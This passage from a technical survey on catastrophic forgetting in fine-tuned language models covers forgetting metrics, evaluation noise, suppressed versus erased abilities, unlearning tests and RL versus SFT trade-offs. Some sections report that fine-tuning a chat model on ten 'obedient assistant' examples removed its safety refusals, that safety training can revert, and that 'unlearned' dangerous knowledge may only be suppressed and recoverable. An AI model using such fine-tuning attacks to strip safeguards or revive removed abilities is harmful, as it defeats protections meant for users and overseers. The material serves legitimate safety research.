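With four options, the model in the example guessed right on 10% of the questions before training and was wrong on 31% afterward. The correction is 3.1%, which leaves 7.9% forgotten. The correction for gains is the same size and leaves 6.9%. Before training, the model truly knew 70% minus 10%, or 60%, of the answers, so it lost about 13% of what it knew. (Harmon and colleagues' own illustration, a drop from 80% to 70% with four options, contains a slip. They give about 6% forgetting, but their formula gives 8%.)

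The formula is only a rough guide, because a model is more likely to guess after training on questions where it guessed before. Suppose a model knows the same 60% of answers before and after training and makes fresh guesses on the rest. The first time, it guesses correctly on 10% of all questions, and three-quarters of those guesses go wrong the second time, so 7.5% of the answers look forgotten. The formula subtracts only 3%, giving 4.5% forgetting, although the model forgot nothing. If the model instead repeats its old guesses, the formula still subtracts 3% when it should subtract nothing.

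### Running the unchanged model twice

Testing the base model twice is a more direct way to find out how many answers change by chance. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues did this in *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026), using Llama-3.1 8B Instruct and about 25,000 questions. They set the temperature to zero, which should make the output repeatable, but tiny numerical differences still flipped 1.3% of the results between right and wrong. Changing the serving software or hardware flipped up to 2.8%. Random sampling at a temperature of 0.3 flipped far more, about 20% of results on a large knowledge test.

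Suppose the second run of the base model in the 200-question example loses 15 answers and gains 14. Chance then accounts for about 15 of the 22 losses after fine-tuning, leaving about 7, or 3.5% of the questions. To find out which answers the model lost because of fine-tuning, the developer has to ask each question several times. A drop from ten right answers in ten attempts to none is convincing evidence of forgetting, but a drop from six to four could easily be chance.

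Kübler and colleagues use an exact version of McNemar's test to check for a net decline. If training caused no net decline, each changed answer is equally likely to be a loss or a gain. The probability of at least 22 losses among 42 changes is then 0.44, so the example provides almost no evidence of a decline. The test can't detect an even exchange of old knowledge for new, so the repeated run is still necessary.

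The share of answers that change also determines how many questions a test needs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general formula that, for single right-or-wrong answers and small declines, simplifies to

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,p}{\delta^2}$$

where $p$ is the share of answers that change and $\delta$ is the decline to detect. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the decline at the usual 5% significance level. With 21% of answers changing, detecting a 3-point decline takes about 1,830 questions and a 1-point decline about 16,500. A test of 200 questions can reliably detect only declines of about 9 points. Miller's own example needs 969 questions for a 3-point difference, but it assumes less variation between the models and no randomness in their answers.

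A result of "no significant change" should therefore include how large a change the test could have missed. Kaplan reports the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. For the 200-question example, that range is 6.3 points either way.

Repeating the test and averaging each question's score reduces the noise from randomness in the model's answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) estimates that on HumanEval, a programming test with only 164 questions, two models must differ by about 11 points to be distinguishable by their averages alone. Comparing them question by question lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. Repeats can't remove the uncertainty from the choice of these 164 questions. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because that changes the behavior being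 tested and can increase the variation between questions.

Related questions give less information about a model's accuracy than the same number of independent ones. One mathematics test has 2,500 questions, but they are 250 problems translated into several languages. Miller found that treating the 2,500 questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.9 points, when the correct figure was 1.6.

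Training adds its own randomness, so a claim about how a training method affects forgetting needs a second run, as does a claim about how it affects weight updates. Kaplan repeated three of the fine-tunes with a different seed, and the results agreed within the margin of error.

When a test covers several benchmarks, Kübler and colleagues recommend pooling the losses and gains to detect a small, widespread decline, and separately testing the benchmark with the strongest evidence of a decline. The second test has to allow for the chance that one of many benchmarks will look bad by luck. They also suggest saving time by removing questions whose results rarely flip. That suits their subject, making models cheaper to run, but it is risky after fine-tuning because the removed questions may include those the base model always gets right, where a loss is most convincing.

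### Forgetting after different kinds of post-training

Harmon and colleagues applied their item-level counts to nearly 30 pairs of models and about 100 sub-benchmarks. They sampled answers at a temperature of 0.6, allowed up to 32,768 tokens for most models and ran each test with at least three seeds. These are the ranges of their overall figures, after the correction for guessing:

| Training | Forgotten | Gained |
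|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on code or mathematics | 6.4–12.9% | 4.2–6.3% |
| Instruction tuning | 6.7–13.0% | 7.4–11.4% |
| Reasoning training from a base model | 5.4–21.4% | 6.7–15.4% |
| Reasoning training from an instruct model, little data | 2.6–7.7% | 5.8–9.1% |
| Reasoning training from an instruct model, much data | 1.3–28.8% | 1.4–9.7% |

Further pretraining caused low to moderate forgetting in most subjects and brought few gains outside the new domain. Larger models in the Qwen2.5-Coder family forgot only slightly less than small ones. Instruction tuning produced clear gains in mathematics, but the overall figures again mask large losses and gains in individual subjects. Qwen2.5-14B lost 8.0% and gained 8.9% overall, but it lost 23.4% and gained 5.1% on general knowledge.

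Reasoning training from a base model brought the largest gains. Four of the five models newly solved about half of the mathematics problems that required a written answer. The fifth, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, often did not follow the requested format and sometimes produced random text in several languages. It accounts for the 21.4% forgetting in the table, while the other four forgot at most 9.3%.

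Training on small amounts of reasoning data caused little forgetting in instruct models. With more data, the results varied widely, and Harmon and colleagues found no single cause. The three models trained narrowly on mathematics or code lost 14.9% to 28.8%, while three OpenThinker models, trained on a broader mix, lost 2.9% to 12.6%. Forgetting did not differ systematically between SFT and RL, but the models compared also had different starting points and data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training method.

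Harmon and colleagues found far less forgetting than many earlier experiments on sequential training, but their figures probably still contain some noise. They think training barely changed INTELLECT-2, so much of its measured 1.3% loss and 1.4% gain may be noise. The noise may be larger in weaker models, which guess more often. Harmon and colleagues also compared their correction with a stricter count that requires two seeds to agree. The two measures correlated strongly across sub-benchmarks, which supports the rankings more than the exact percentages.

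Some categories are also narrow. The largest losses were often in "culture" (up to 29% after reasoning training from a base model), but that category contains only two tasks, one on sports and one on movie recommendations.

Averaging a fine-tuned model's weights with those of its starting checkpoint did not reliably restore what the model had lost. Averaging failed for two models whose updates were about 20% and 87% of the size of the original weights, and slightly helped one whose update was 1.8%. Three models are too few to establish how large an update can be before averaging stops helping.

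### Wrong format or lost knowledge

A fine-tuned model may give a correct answer in a form that the scoring program can't parse. When Harmon and colleagues tested code-trained models without worked examples in the prompt, the models seemed to have forgotten a lot, partly because they put their answers inside code. Adding a few examples removed much of the apparent loss, so the researchers gave examples to base models and written formatting rules to instruction-tuned models. This tests knowledge more fairly, but comparisons between the two types of model then change the prompt as well as the model, and some of the gains may come from easier prompts.

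A consistent drop in test scores can come from the answer format rather than from forgetting. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), all 12 fine-tuned versions showed a commonsense deficit, which came to 3.0 points. When the researchers asked the same questions in a constrained answer format, the deficit became a gain of 1.7 points. Testing more training runs does not correct this kind of error if every run has the same scoring problem.

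*Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examined 300 trivia questions that a model had answered correctly before SFT and incorrectly after. In 77.3% of cases, the new answer had the wrong format or was too wordy for the exact-match scorer. With four examples added to the prompt, the model answered 90.0% of the 300 correctly. Some of these answers might have been correct on any second attempt, so the same prompt should also be tested on questions that the model got right both before and after SFT, to see how many it now gets wrong.

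A retention report should count unreadable answers separately from wrong ones, and a person or a second model should check a sample of both. Unreadable answers are still a fault if other software depends on the format. Recovering an answer with a better prompt is only the first step in telling a hidden ability from a lost one. Telling them apart may require probes of the model's internal activations.

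### Forgetting over several tasks

When a developer trains a model on several tasks in a row, a single comparison of the first and last checkpoints hides what happened in between. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, test every task after every stage and record the results in a matrix $R$, where $R_{i,j}$ is the accuracy on task $j$ after training on task $i$. Here is an example with three tasks:

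| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 80% | 35% | 20% |
| After training on task 2 | 85% | 75% | 30% |
| After training on task 3 | 70% | 65% | 90% |

The average of the last row is 75%. Backward transfer compares each earlier task's final accuracy with its accuracy just after the model learned it:

$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,j} - R_{j,j}\right)$$

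In the example, backward transfer is $((70-80)+(65-75))/2 = -10$ points. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato use the term for the net change, whereas Harmon and colleagues use it for gains alone.

Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, measure forgetting from the best earlier accuracy instead:

$$\text{Average forgetting} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(\max_{i<T} R_{i,j} - R_{T,j}\right)$$

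This gives $((85-70)+(75-65))/2 = 12.5$ points. It is larger because training on task 2 raised task 1 to 85%, and training on task 3 then erased that gain too. But the best of many noisy scores tends to be a lucky one, so average forgetting can grow with the number of stages even if the model's abilities stay the same. Repeated tests at each stage reduce this bias.

Forgetting scores need to be reported alongside scores on the new task, because a model that learns nothing new also shows no forgetting. Developers can then compare what the model learned with what it retained when they choose training settings.

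For a language model, the matrix also needs a first row for the base model and extra columns for abilities that no stage trains, such as Spanish or arithmetic. Without them, it can show perfect retention of all three tasks while the model loses much of what it learned in pretraining.

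## Telling hidden abilities from lost ones

A fine-tuned model can fail a test that its base model passed either because training overwrote the knowledge the test requires (erasure) or because the model no longer uses that knowledge, though it is still in the weights (suppression). A suppressed skill may be easy to restore, and so may dangerous knowledge that a developer tried to remove but only suppressed.

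### Recovery tests

The easiest test is to try a different prompt. If it restores the ability without changing the weights, as four examples did for most of the lost trivia answers described earlier, the ability was probably suppressed. The prompt must not contain the answer or be enough to teach the skill. The tester can check this by giving the same prompt to a model that never had the ability.

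Failing to recover an ability with a prompt proves much less, because another prompt might work. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) nevertheless treats an ability as concealed if a prompt, password or trigger recovers it, and as erased if none does. By this standard, the unlearning methods RMU and NPO erase knowledge, even though light fine-tuning can bring some of it back. This standard is reasonable for a model that people can only query, but not for one whose weights they can download and train.

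Linear probes are used to check whether the information is still inside the network. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), linear models fitted to the activations of two image networks after forgetting came within one percent of the networks' original accuracy. In *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026), a network's accuracy on its first task fell from 54.8% to zero. A new linear output layer brought it back to 41.5% with the rest of the network frozen.

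But a probe learns from its own training examples. In the same experiment, a probe on the network's first block reached 66.9%, well above the original accuracy, and retained knowledge alone can't explain a recovery of 122%. A fair comparison would fit the same probe to a network that never learned the task. Even then, a successful probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model can use it.

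Brief retraining tests whether an ability returns faster than a model could learn it from scratch. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) started with Llama-2-7B-Chat, a chat model that refused every harmful request in a standard test. They trained it for ten rounds on ten examples that recast it as an absolutely obedient assistant, and its safety score fell from 100% to 0%. They then trained it for ten rounds on ten refusals, and the score rose to about 99%.

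It seems unlikely that ten examples could rebuild all of the original safety training. But refusing is a simple behavior, and ten refusals may be enough to teach much of it from scratch. Giving the same ten examples to a base model without safety training would show how much of the behavior they can teach.

Retraining on unrelated material avoids part of this problem, since it can't teach the missing facts. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, recall experiments from the 1980s and 1990s in which small networks recovered forgotten associations while learning unrelated ones. Similarly, when Zheng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on eight tasks in turn, accuracy on an earlier task sometimes fell to zero and rebounded during a later one. Later tasks can still teach an answer format that the earlier task shares, so researchers need to check that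 the material is unrelated in format as well as content.

The remaining test is to restore whole layers of the base model or undo part of the weight update. Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, kept only the strongest singular directions of each weight update and undid the rest. Averaged over the benchmarks that fine-tuning had damaged, this recovered 81% of the lost performance, and the models kept 97% of their performance on the new task.

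Restoring selected layers to their base weights is a useful repair, but it is weak evidence that fine-tuning only suppressed the ability, because the base weights already contain it. Undoing the entire update would recover everything, even if fine-tuning had erased the ability completely. Restoring selected layers therefore shows where the damage occurred, but it is evidence of suppression only if the restored part is too small to hold the ability. *HyperRepair* (2026) instead freezes the fine-tuned weights and adds a generated correction, but the correction might be supplying the ability.

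### Spurious forgetting

Zheng and colleagues' main experiment avoids the problem of reteaching by using facts that nobody could infer. They invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. They trained a new language model on statements about 100,000 of these people, then trained it to answer questions about the same people (Task 0), and finally to answer questions about 20,000 people it had not seen (Task 1).

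In the first 150 steps of Task 1, accuracy on the first token of the old answers fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. It later rose slowly to about 20%.

To find out whether the old facts had survived, Zheng and colleagues took checkpoints from throughout training, retrained each for one pass on half of the Task 0 data and tested it on the other half. The people in the data were invented, and one person's birthday can't be worked out from another's, so this retraining could teach the question format but not the missing answers. Recovered accuracy stayed near 100% during the collapse and was still 96% at the end of Task 1, even though the whole answer had to match, which is stricter than checking the first token. Nearly all of the loss was therefore suppression, which they call spurious forgetting.

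They summarize the idea as "task performance = task alignment + underlying knowledge", where task alignment is the ability to apply knowledge to a particular task. A product would fit their results better than a sum, because a model with almost all the knowledge but little alignment scored only about 10%.

The weight changes fit this account. The first 150 steps of Task 1 moved the weights within nearly the same space as Task 0 training had, apparently undoing that training. Later steps moved the lowest layers in almost perpendicular directions. Zheng and colleagues therefore tried freezing those layers and the input embeddings during Task 1.

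| Training on Task 1 | Task 0 accuracy | Task 1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 11.2% | 99.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 13.5% | 99.9% |
| Subtracting part of the early update | 22.6% | 99.4% |
| Lowest 8 layers frozen | 39.7% | 99.9% |
| Lowest 7 layers frozen, stopping early | 44.2% | 99.9% |
| Replaying 20% of the old data | 76.9% | 99.9% |
| Replaying 50% of the old data | 80.6% | 99.9% |

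Freezing was the best method that needed no old data, but it still left more than half of the old answers wrong. The evidence for suppression comes from the recovery test. Freezing's success doesn't add to it, because freezing weights would also protect them from erasure.

The best number of layers to freeze also varied a lot on real tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning on the ten obedience examples produced a jailbreak rate of 99.8%. Freezing three layers reduced it to 79.6%, and freezing six reduced it to 1.2%. When the researchers edited facts in ten rounds, freezing six layers lowered the success rate from 62.5% to 51.5%, because the model could no longer learn the edits well. Freezing just one layer after the first round raised it to 70.9%.

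*Real-Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Wang, 2025) proposes fixed cutoffs for detecting spurious forgetting during training, including a limit of 0.3 on how far representations may move, and reports 86% to 91% accuracy. A universal cutoff is hard to trust because the size of representations varies so much between layers and models.

### How one shared shift can hide many facts

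Palit and colleagues offer an explanation for how so much knowledge can disappear and return. They trained a transformer on facts about two groups of invented people, A and B, with the answers for each group drawn from separate lists. For example, people in A might come from one set of cities and people in B from another. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers all came from B's lists.

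Recall of A collapsed, then partly recovered as the model learned the new people, even though A never reappeared in training. Recall then declined slowly. When the new answers came from both lists, recall of A only declined slowly.

Questions about hometowns all look much alike to the network, so learning that the new answers come from B's list also changes how it processes questions about A. In a simplified model, the hidden vector $h_a$ of an old fact moves as

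$$\dot{h}_a \approx -\alpha\,\bar{\delta}$$

where $\alpha$ measures how similar the questions are and $\bar\delta$ is the average gradient from the new facts. The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so all their vectors shift together.

Suppose the correct city for someone in A has a score of 5, the best wrong city on A's list has 3, and the best city on B's list has 2. If the shift adds 4 to every city on B's list, the best B city rises to 6 and becomes the model's answer. The correct city still beats the best wrong A city by 2 points, and subtracting the shift makes it the top answer again. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the average change in scores from their transformer's output, the collapse disappeared and only the slow erosion remained.

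The model recovered without intervention because the shift eventually interfered with the new facts too. Normalization keeps each vector at a fixed length, so a large shared component makes the part that identifies an individual smaller. Once the model had learned the new individuals, training reduced the shift.

The same pattern appeared in OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained model, when it learned random facts about invented people. When it learned the manufacturers of real products instead, it never regained the old facts during training. Palit and colleagues think the shift stayed useful there because the type of product hints at the type of manufacturer, but the two sets of new facts also differed in other ways.

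Removing the strongest direction from each weight update restored most of the old facts in both cases, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. Because this edit restores very little of the base model, its success is better evidence that the old facts were suppressed than a large-scale repair would be. The edit also lowered recall of the new facts.

Abro and Tahir did nearly the opposite, keeping the strongest directions and discarding the weak ones, and they also recovered lost abilities. The two groups studied different kinds of training and different losses, so both results may be right. There is no general rule yet for telling which part of an unfamiliar fine-tune's update is hiding or damaging an ability.

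### Two timescales

Suppression can also turn into erasure if training continues. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured the two separately in an artificial grammar with fully known rules.

Each sequence in their main experiment starts as a single symbol. At each of four levels, every symbol expands into a pair, which produces a sequence of 16 tokens. There are 24 possible symbols, and each has six equally likely expansions, which act as synonyms. No two symbols share an expansion, so every valid sequence has only one possible structure. The researchers trained a small transformer on this grammar, deleted three of each symbol's six expansions from the grammar at every level, and fine-tuned the model on sequences generated from the rest. They added no new expansions that could overwrite the deleted ones.

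To measure behavior, they had the model write sequences and counted how often it used a deleted rule. To measure representations, they took a sequence $x$, replaced one expansion with a deleted synonym to get $Rx$, and compared the model's standardized hidden vectors:

$$q^R = \frac{1}{d}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\hat h(x)\cdot \hat h(Rx)\right]$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors. If the model still treats the deleted expansion as a synonym, $q^R$ is close to 1. If it has forgotten the connection, $q^R$ falls toward the value for two different symbols.

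Use of deleted rules dropped from one half to nearly zero, starting at the lowest level. The time this took at level $\ell$ grew roughly as $m_{\text{keep}}^{\ell/2}$, where $m_{\text{keep}}$ is the number of rules kept per symbol. With three kept, each level took about 1.7 times as long as the one below it, and the top level took about 5.2 times as long as the bottom. Meanwhile, $q^R$ stayed close to 1 and began to fall only after orders of magnitude more training, at about the same time at all measured levels.

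A linear probe gave the same result, and its design deals with the risk of relearning. Luo and colleagues fitted the probe only on sequences that used the kept rules, then tested it on sequences that used the deleted rules. The probe could succeed only if the model still represented deleted and kept synonyms in the same way.

Prompting was less informative. When the researchers supplied the first half of a sequence, written partly with deleted rules, the model usually interpreted it correctly but continued almost entirely with kept rules. A tester who relied on this prompt would have wrongly concluded that the model had lost the deleted rules.

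When retrained on the full grammar after suppression but before the representations decayed, the model relearned the rules at the upper three levels much faster than an untrained network learned them. Most of this advantage later vanished, but relearning began to slow while the probe was still almost perfect, because fine-tuning kept making the deleted rules less probable. Slow relearning can therefore indicate either deeper suppression or erasure. This experiment used a single random seed.

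### How the learning rate changes the two timescales

Luo and colleagues attribute suppression to a steady push from the training data and representational decay to accumulated noise. With Adam, the optimizer they used, each step is roughly as large as the learning rate $\eta$. If the steps all point the same way, a weight moves about $\eta t$ in $t$ steps. If their directions are random, most of them cancel out and it moves only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The time needed to move a distance $D$ is then

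$$t_{\text{steady}} \approx \frac{D}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{noise}} \approx \left(\frac{D}{\eta}\right)^2$$

Halving the learning rate doubles the time until a behavior is suppressed and quadruples the time until its representation decays. Suppose that at a learning rate of 0.0001, suppression takes 1,000 steps and decay takes a million:

| Learning rate | Behavior suppressed | Representation decayed | Ratio |
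|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 500 steps | 250,000 steps | 500 |
| 0.0001 | 1,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps | 1,000 |
| 0.00005 | 2,000 steps | 4,000,000 steps | 2,000 |

If a developer halves the learning rate and stops training as soon as the behavior disappears, training takes twice as many steps but gets only half as far toward the point where the underlying skill decays. The lower rate therefore helps preserve skills, which is a drawback when the goal is to remove dangerous ones.

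The measurements followed both rules at three learning rates spanning a factor of ten. In another test, the researchers changed the loss so that it stopped lowering the probability of tokens that were already very unlikely. Use of deleted rules leveled off at a small value, but $q^R$ decayed on the same schedule as before, as expected if noise caused the decay. Pulling the weights back toward their pretrained values delayed or prevented the decay.

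The quadrupling rule can fail when training uses weight decay, which takes effect over about $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the decay strength. With $\eta = 0.0001$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, that is 100,000 steps. In the example above, weight decay would destroy the representation long before noise did, and halving the learning rate would only double the time to 200,000 steps.

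### The bilingual replication

To test the idea on natural language, Luo and colleagues trained a 34-million-weight transformer on documents that switched at random between English and French sentences. They then fine-tuned it on English alone. Well before step 100, the model stopped writing French.

The representation measure compared French sentences with shuffled versions of the same words. A model that understands French should represent the two differently. The difference began to disappear only after about 100 steps. French context also still helped predict English sentences after the model had stopped writing French.

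French became harder to relearn at around the same point. After 100 steps of English-only training, the model recovered its French almost immediately when retrained. After 1,000 steps or more, it needed nearly as much retraining as a model that had only ever learned English. Fine-tuning on French instead of English gave similar results, as did repeating the experiment with English and Turkish.

The gap is much narrower here than in the artificial grammar. One hundred steps in this experiment are about 3.3 million tokens, which an ordinary fine-tune can easily exceed. The model is tiny, so the figure may not apply to larger ones. When the researchers removed formatting styles such as tab indentation from Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion weights, they found a similar separation only "in limited cases". They tested the learning-rate rule only on the grammar. There is good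 evidence that behavior can change before representations do, but nobody yet knows how long the gap lasts in a large model.

### Reversion toward pretrained behavior

If fine-tuning mostly suppresses behavior, later training might easily bring the old behavior back. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that models tend to return to their pretrained behavior because pretraining used far more data. They call this elasticity and compare it to springs in series:

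$$F \propto |\mathcal{D}_i| \cdot \Delta D_{\text{KL}}$$

Here $|\mathcal{D}_i|$ is the size of a dataset and $\Delta D_{\text{KL}}$ is how much further the model's output moves from that dataset when something disturbs the model. The product of the two is the same for every dataset, so if pretraining used 10,000 times as much data as safety training, a disturbance should damage the fit to the safety data 10,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data.

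Ji and colleagues saved three successive checkpoints during SFT. Training a later checkpoint on the outputs of an earlier one gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, which they interpret as resistance to moving away from pretraining. The difference was substantial in some comparisons (0.159 against 0.202) but tiny in others (0.1719 against 0.1721).

They also trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, such as safe answers or favorable film reviews, followed by 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models with more positive training started out better but declined faster during the negative training and ended up worse. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

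The size of the pretraining data is a doubtful explanation for these results. The theorem assumes that the model trains on all the datasets pooled, whereas developers train on them in sequence. The loss comparison uses different target texts in each direction, and the earlier checkpoint's outputs may be easier to predict. The later checkpoint was also trained from the earlier one, so it was returning to a recent state. In the other experiment, the negative examples directly taught the negative behavior, so the score could fall without the model returning to its pretrained state.

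Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, propose a different cause. In the simplest version of their theory, SFT includes a rebound term

$$F_{\text{rebound}} = -\pi^{+}\sum_i (\tilde\pi_i^{+})^2 + \pi^{-}\sum_i (\tilde\pi_i^{-})^2$$

where $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ are the probabilities of aligned and unaligned answers, and each sum measures how narrowly answers of that kind concentrate on a few tokens. Suppose both sums are 0.5. A model that gives aligned answers 90% of the time has a rebound of −0.4, which pushes it toward unaligned answers. At 10% the rebound is +0.4, and at 50% it is zero. The push is always away from the dominant behavior, even if that behavior came from pretraining.

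As this predicts, models that Huang and colleagues had trained to misbehave returned to normal after a few steps on harmless data. Models with narrower safety training also lost it faster, including when they were later trained on ordinary instructions unrelated to safety.

Another result is harder to explain as simple reversion. The researchers trained models on a behavior for different lengths of time, reversed it until their scores were back near baseline, and then trained them on it again. The models with longer initial training relearned it faster, so that training still had an effect on them that was not visible in their scores. Huang and colleagues did not directly measure the forces in their theory, and they tested only supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on limited data.

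Models also don't always revert to their pretrained behavior. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes models that were trained further on a substantial number of tokens of harmless capability data and did not return to the level of alignment they had at the end of pretraining. Fine-tuned behavior can clearly be fragile, but there is only weak evidence that models tend to return to their pretrained behavior in particular.

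### What suppression means for unlearning claims

Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge or abilities from a model. A developer who shows only that the model no longer produces the unwanted answers has shown at most that the knowledge or ability is suppressed, not that it is gone. In Luo and colleagues' grammar, a model could almost completely stop using a rule and still represent it well enough to interpret it in context.

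Whether an ability is hidden or lost depends partly on how the developer removed it. *Continual Forgetting for Pre-trained Vision Models* (2024) compares two ways of making an image classifier forget certain categories. When the researchers masked only the output weights for those categories, retraining the output layer brought accuracy on them back to about 70%. When they changed the layers underneath, the same retraining brought accuracy back to only about 17%. Some of that 17% may be new learning, since the retraining data included the forgotten categories.

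A convincing test compares the treated model with one that never had the knowledge. If the knowledge is gone, prompts and probes should recover no more of it from the treated model than from the other, and the treated model should relearn it no faster than the other learns it. The bilingual experiment came close to this standard by comparing how quickly the fine-tuned model relearned French with how quickly a model trained only on English learned it. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* uses an easier baseline, facts that the model never knew, and finds that after unlearning with RMU or NPO, its internal readout for the unlearned facts falls to the level for those never-known facts.

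Training a comparison model from scratch may be too expensive when the model is large. A developer can instead teach the model a set of invented facts, apply the unlearning method, and compare how quickly the model relearns those facts with how quickly it learns new, equally arbitrary ones. This tests the method more than it tests whether a particular dangerous skill was removed, because such a skill may draw on knowledge from many parts of pretraining.

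The evidence needed depends on who will have access to the model. If users can only send prompts, it may be enough to show that the ability stays suppressed under determined prompting. If they can download or fine-tune the weights, the developer should report how many examples and training steps it took to bring the ability back, or how many were tried without success.

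## Choosing training settings that limit forgetting

How much a model forgets while learning a new task depends partly on where the training answers come from and on the learning rate. Several studies since 2025 have concluded that on-policy training protects old abilities while SFT damages them, but more recent experiments suggest that a high learning rate caused much of that damage.

### The case for on-policy training

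In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared SFT with RL on four tasks. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, which requires choosing the right software call for a request. They also trained a robot-control model with 7 billion weights to pick up a can. For RL on the language tasks, they used GRPO, which scores each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt. The reward depended only on success, and they used no KL penalty.

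In one study, researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs that reinforcement learning (RL) and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) achieved between learning a new task and keeping old abilities. RL improved performance on the new task with almost no loss on six benchmarks of existing abilities, including MMLU and IFEval. SFT reached similar scores on the new task but lost old abilities, most sharply in mathematics.

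Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same pattern in Llama and Qwen chat models with 1 billion to 8 billion weights. They trained each model on IFEval, MMLU or Countdown, a game where players use arithmetic to reach a target number. They tested it on the other two tasks, as well as one mathematics and two safety benchmarks. The answers used for SFT came from a Llama model with 70 billion weights. The table shows the percentage points gained on the new task and lost on the others.

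| Model and new task | SFT gain | SFT loss | GRPO gain | GRPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

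RL differs from SFT in several ways, and both groups tried to find which one explains why RL causes less forgetting. Chen and colleagues removed the KL penalty from GRPO, which made little difference except when they trained Llama models on IFEval. On the chemistry task, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal tested an on-policy method that uses only correct answers, and it caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. An off-policy method that also uses wrong answers caused about as much forgetting as SFT. These results suggest that RL causes less forgetting because the model trains on answers it generated itself.

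Chen and colleagues found that SFT caused severe forgetting even when it used correct answers the model had written before training. When they generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data, SFT matched its usual accuracy with little or no forgetting, so the answers can be up to one pass old.

### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal propose that forgetting depends on how far the model's answers move on the new task:

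$$\text{shift} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{new task}}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x))\big]$$

where $\pi_0$ is the base model and $\pi$ the fine-tuned one. A developer can measure this shift without knowing which old abilities to test.

One experiment tested the idea in a small image network that had learned to classify both handwritten digits and clothing. The network was then fine-tuned only to tell even digits from odd ones, and forgetting was measured on the clothing. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many different sets of answers were equally accurate.

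Suppose the network gives an image of a 4 the labels 0, 4 and 8 with probabilities of 30%, 20% and 10%, and odd labels with the remaining 40%. Training it to label every even digit 0 gives perfect accuracy and a KL divergence of $\ln(1/0.3) = 1.20$, with the fine-tuned network as $P$. If training instead removes the odd labels and keeps the even labels in the same proportions (50%, 33% and 17%), the network is just as accurate, but the divergence is only $\ln(1/0.6) = 0.51$.

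A curve fitted to the shift explained 96% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2 = 0.96$) across SFT and RL runs. $R^2$ was only 0.34 to 0.58 for measures of weight change and 0.52 to 0.55 for measures of activation change. In the language models, $R^2$ for the shift was 0.71.

Longer or more aggressive training can increase both the shift and forgetting, so a correlation between them doesn't prove that one causes the other. An experiment with "oracle" labels provides stronger evidence. The researchers calculated the perfectly accurate labels closest to the network's original answers, as in the second case above, and SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than RL did. SFT on answers from an RL-trained model matched RL's trade-off. So SFT can retain old abilities well if its target answers are close to what the model would already say.

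Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal also prove that, under simplified conditions, RL settles on the solution closest to the starting model. Neural networks generally don't meet those conditions. The proof also measures KL divergence in the opposite direction from the one that best predicted forgetting, though in the digit experiment the proof's direction predicted it almost as well, with an $R^2$ of 0.93.

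Chen and colleagues found a weaker correlation in their language models, 0.52, between the shift and the loss of old abilities. A straight line would therefore explain about 27% of the variation. The correlation may be weaker partly because they combined tasks with very different KL values. In the Llama model with 1 billion weights, GRPO on Countdown produced a KL divergence of 70.6 and no loss, while SFT on the model's own MMLU answers produced a divergence of 39.3 and a loss of 34.6 points.

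Even on a single task, a larger shift did not always mean more forgetting. For the same model on MMLU, SFT on the larger Llama model's answers produced a shift of 48.4 but a smaller loss, 28.9 points. KL divergence is therefore useful for spotting unusual runs on one task, but it provides no good basis for a universal limit.

### Self-distillation fine-tuning

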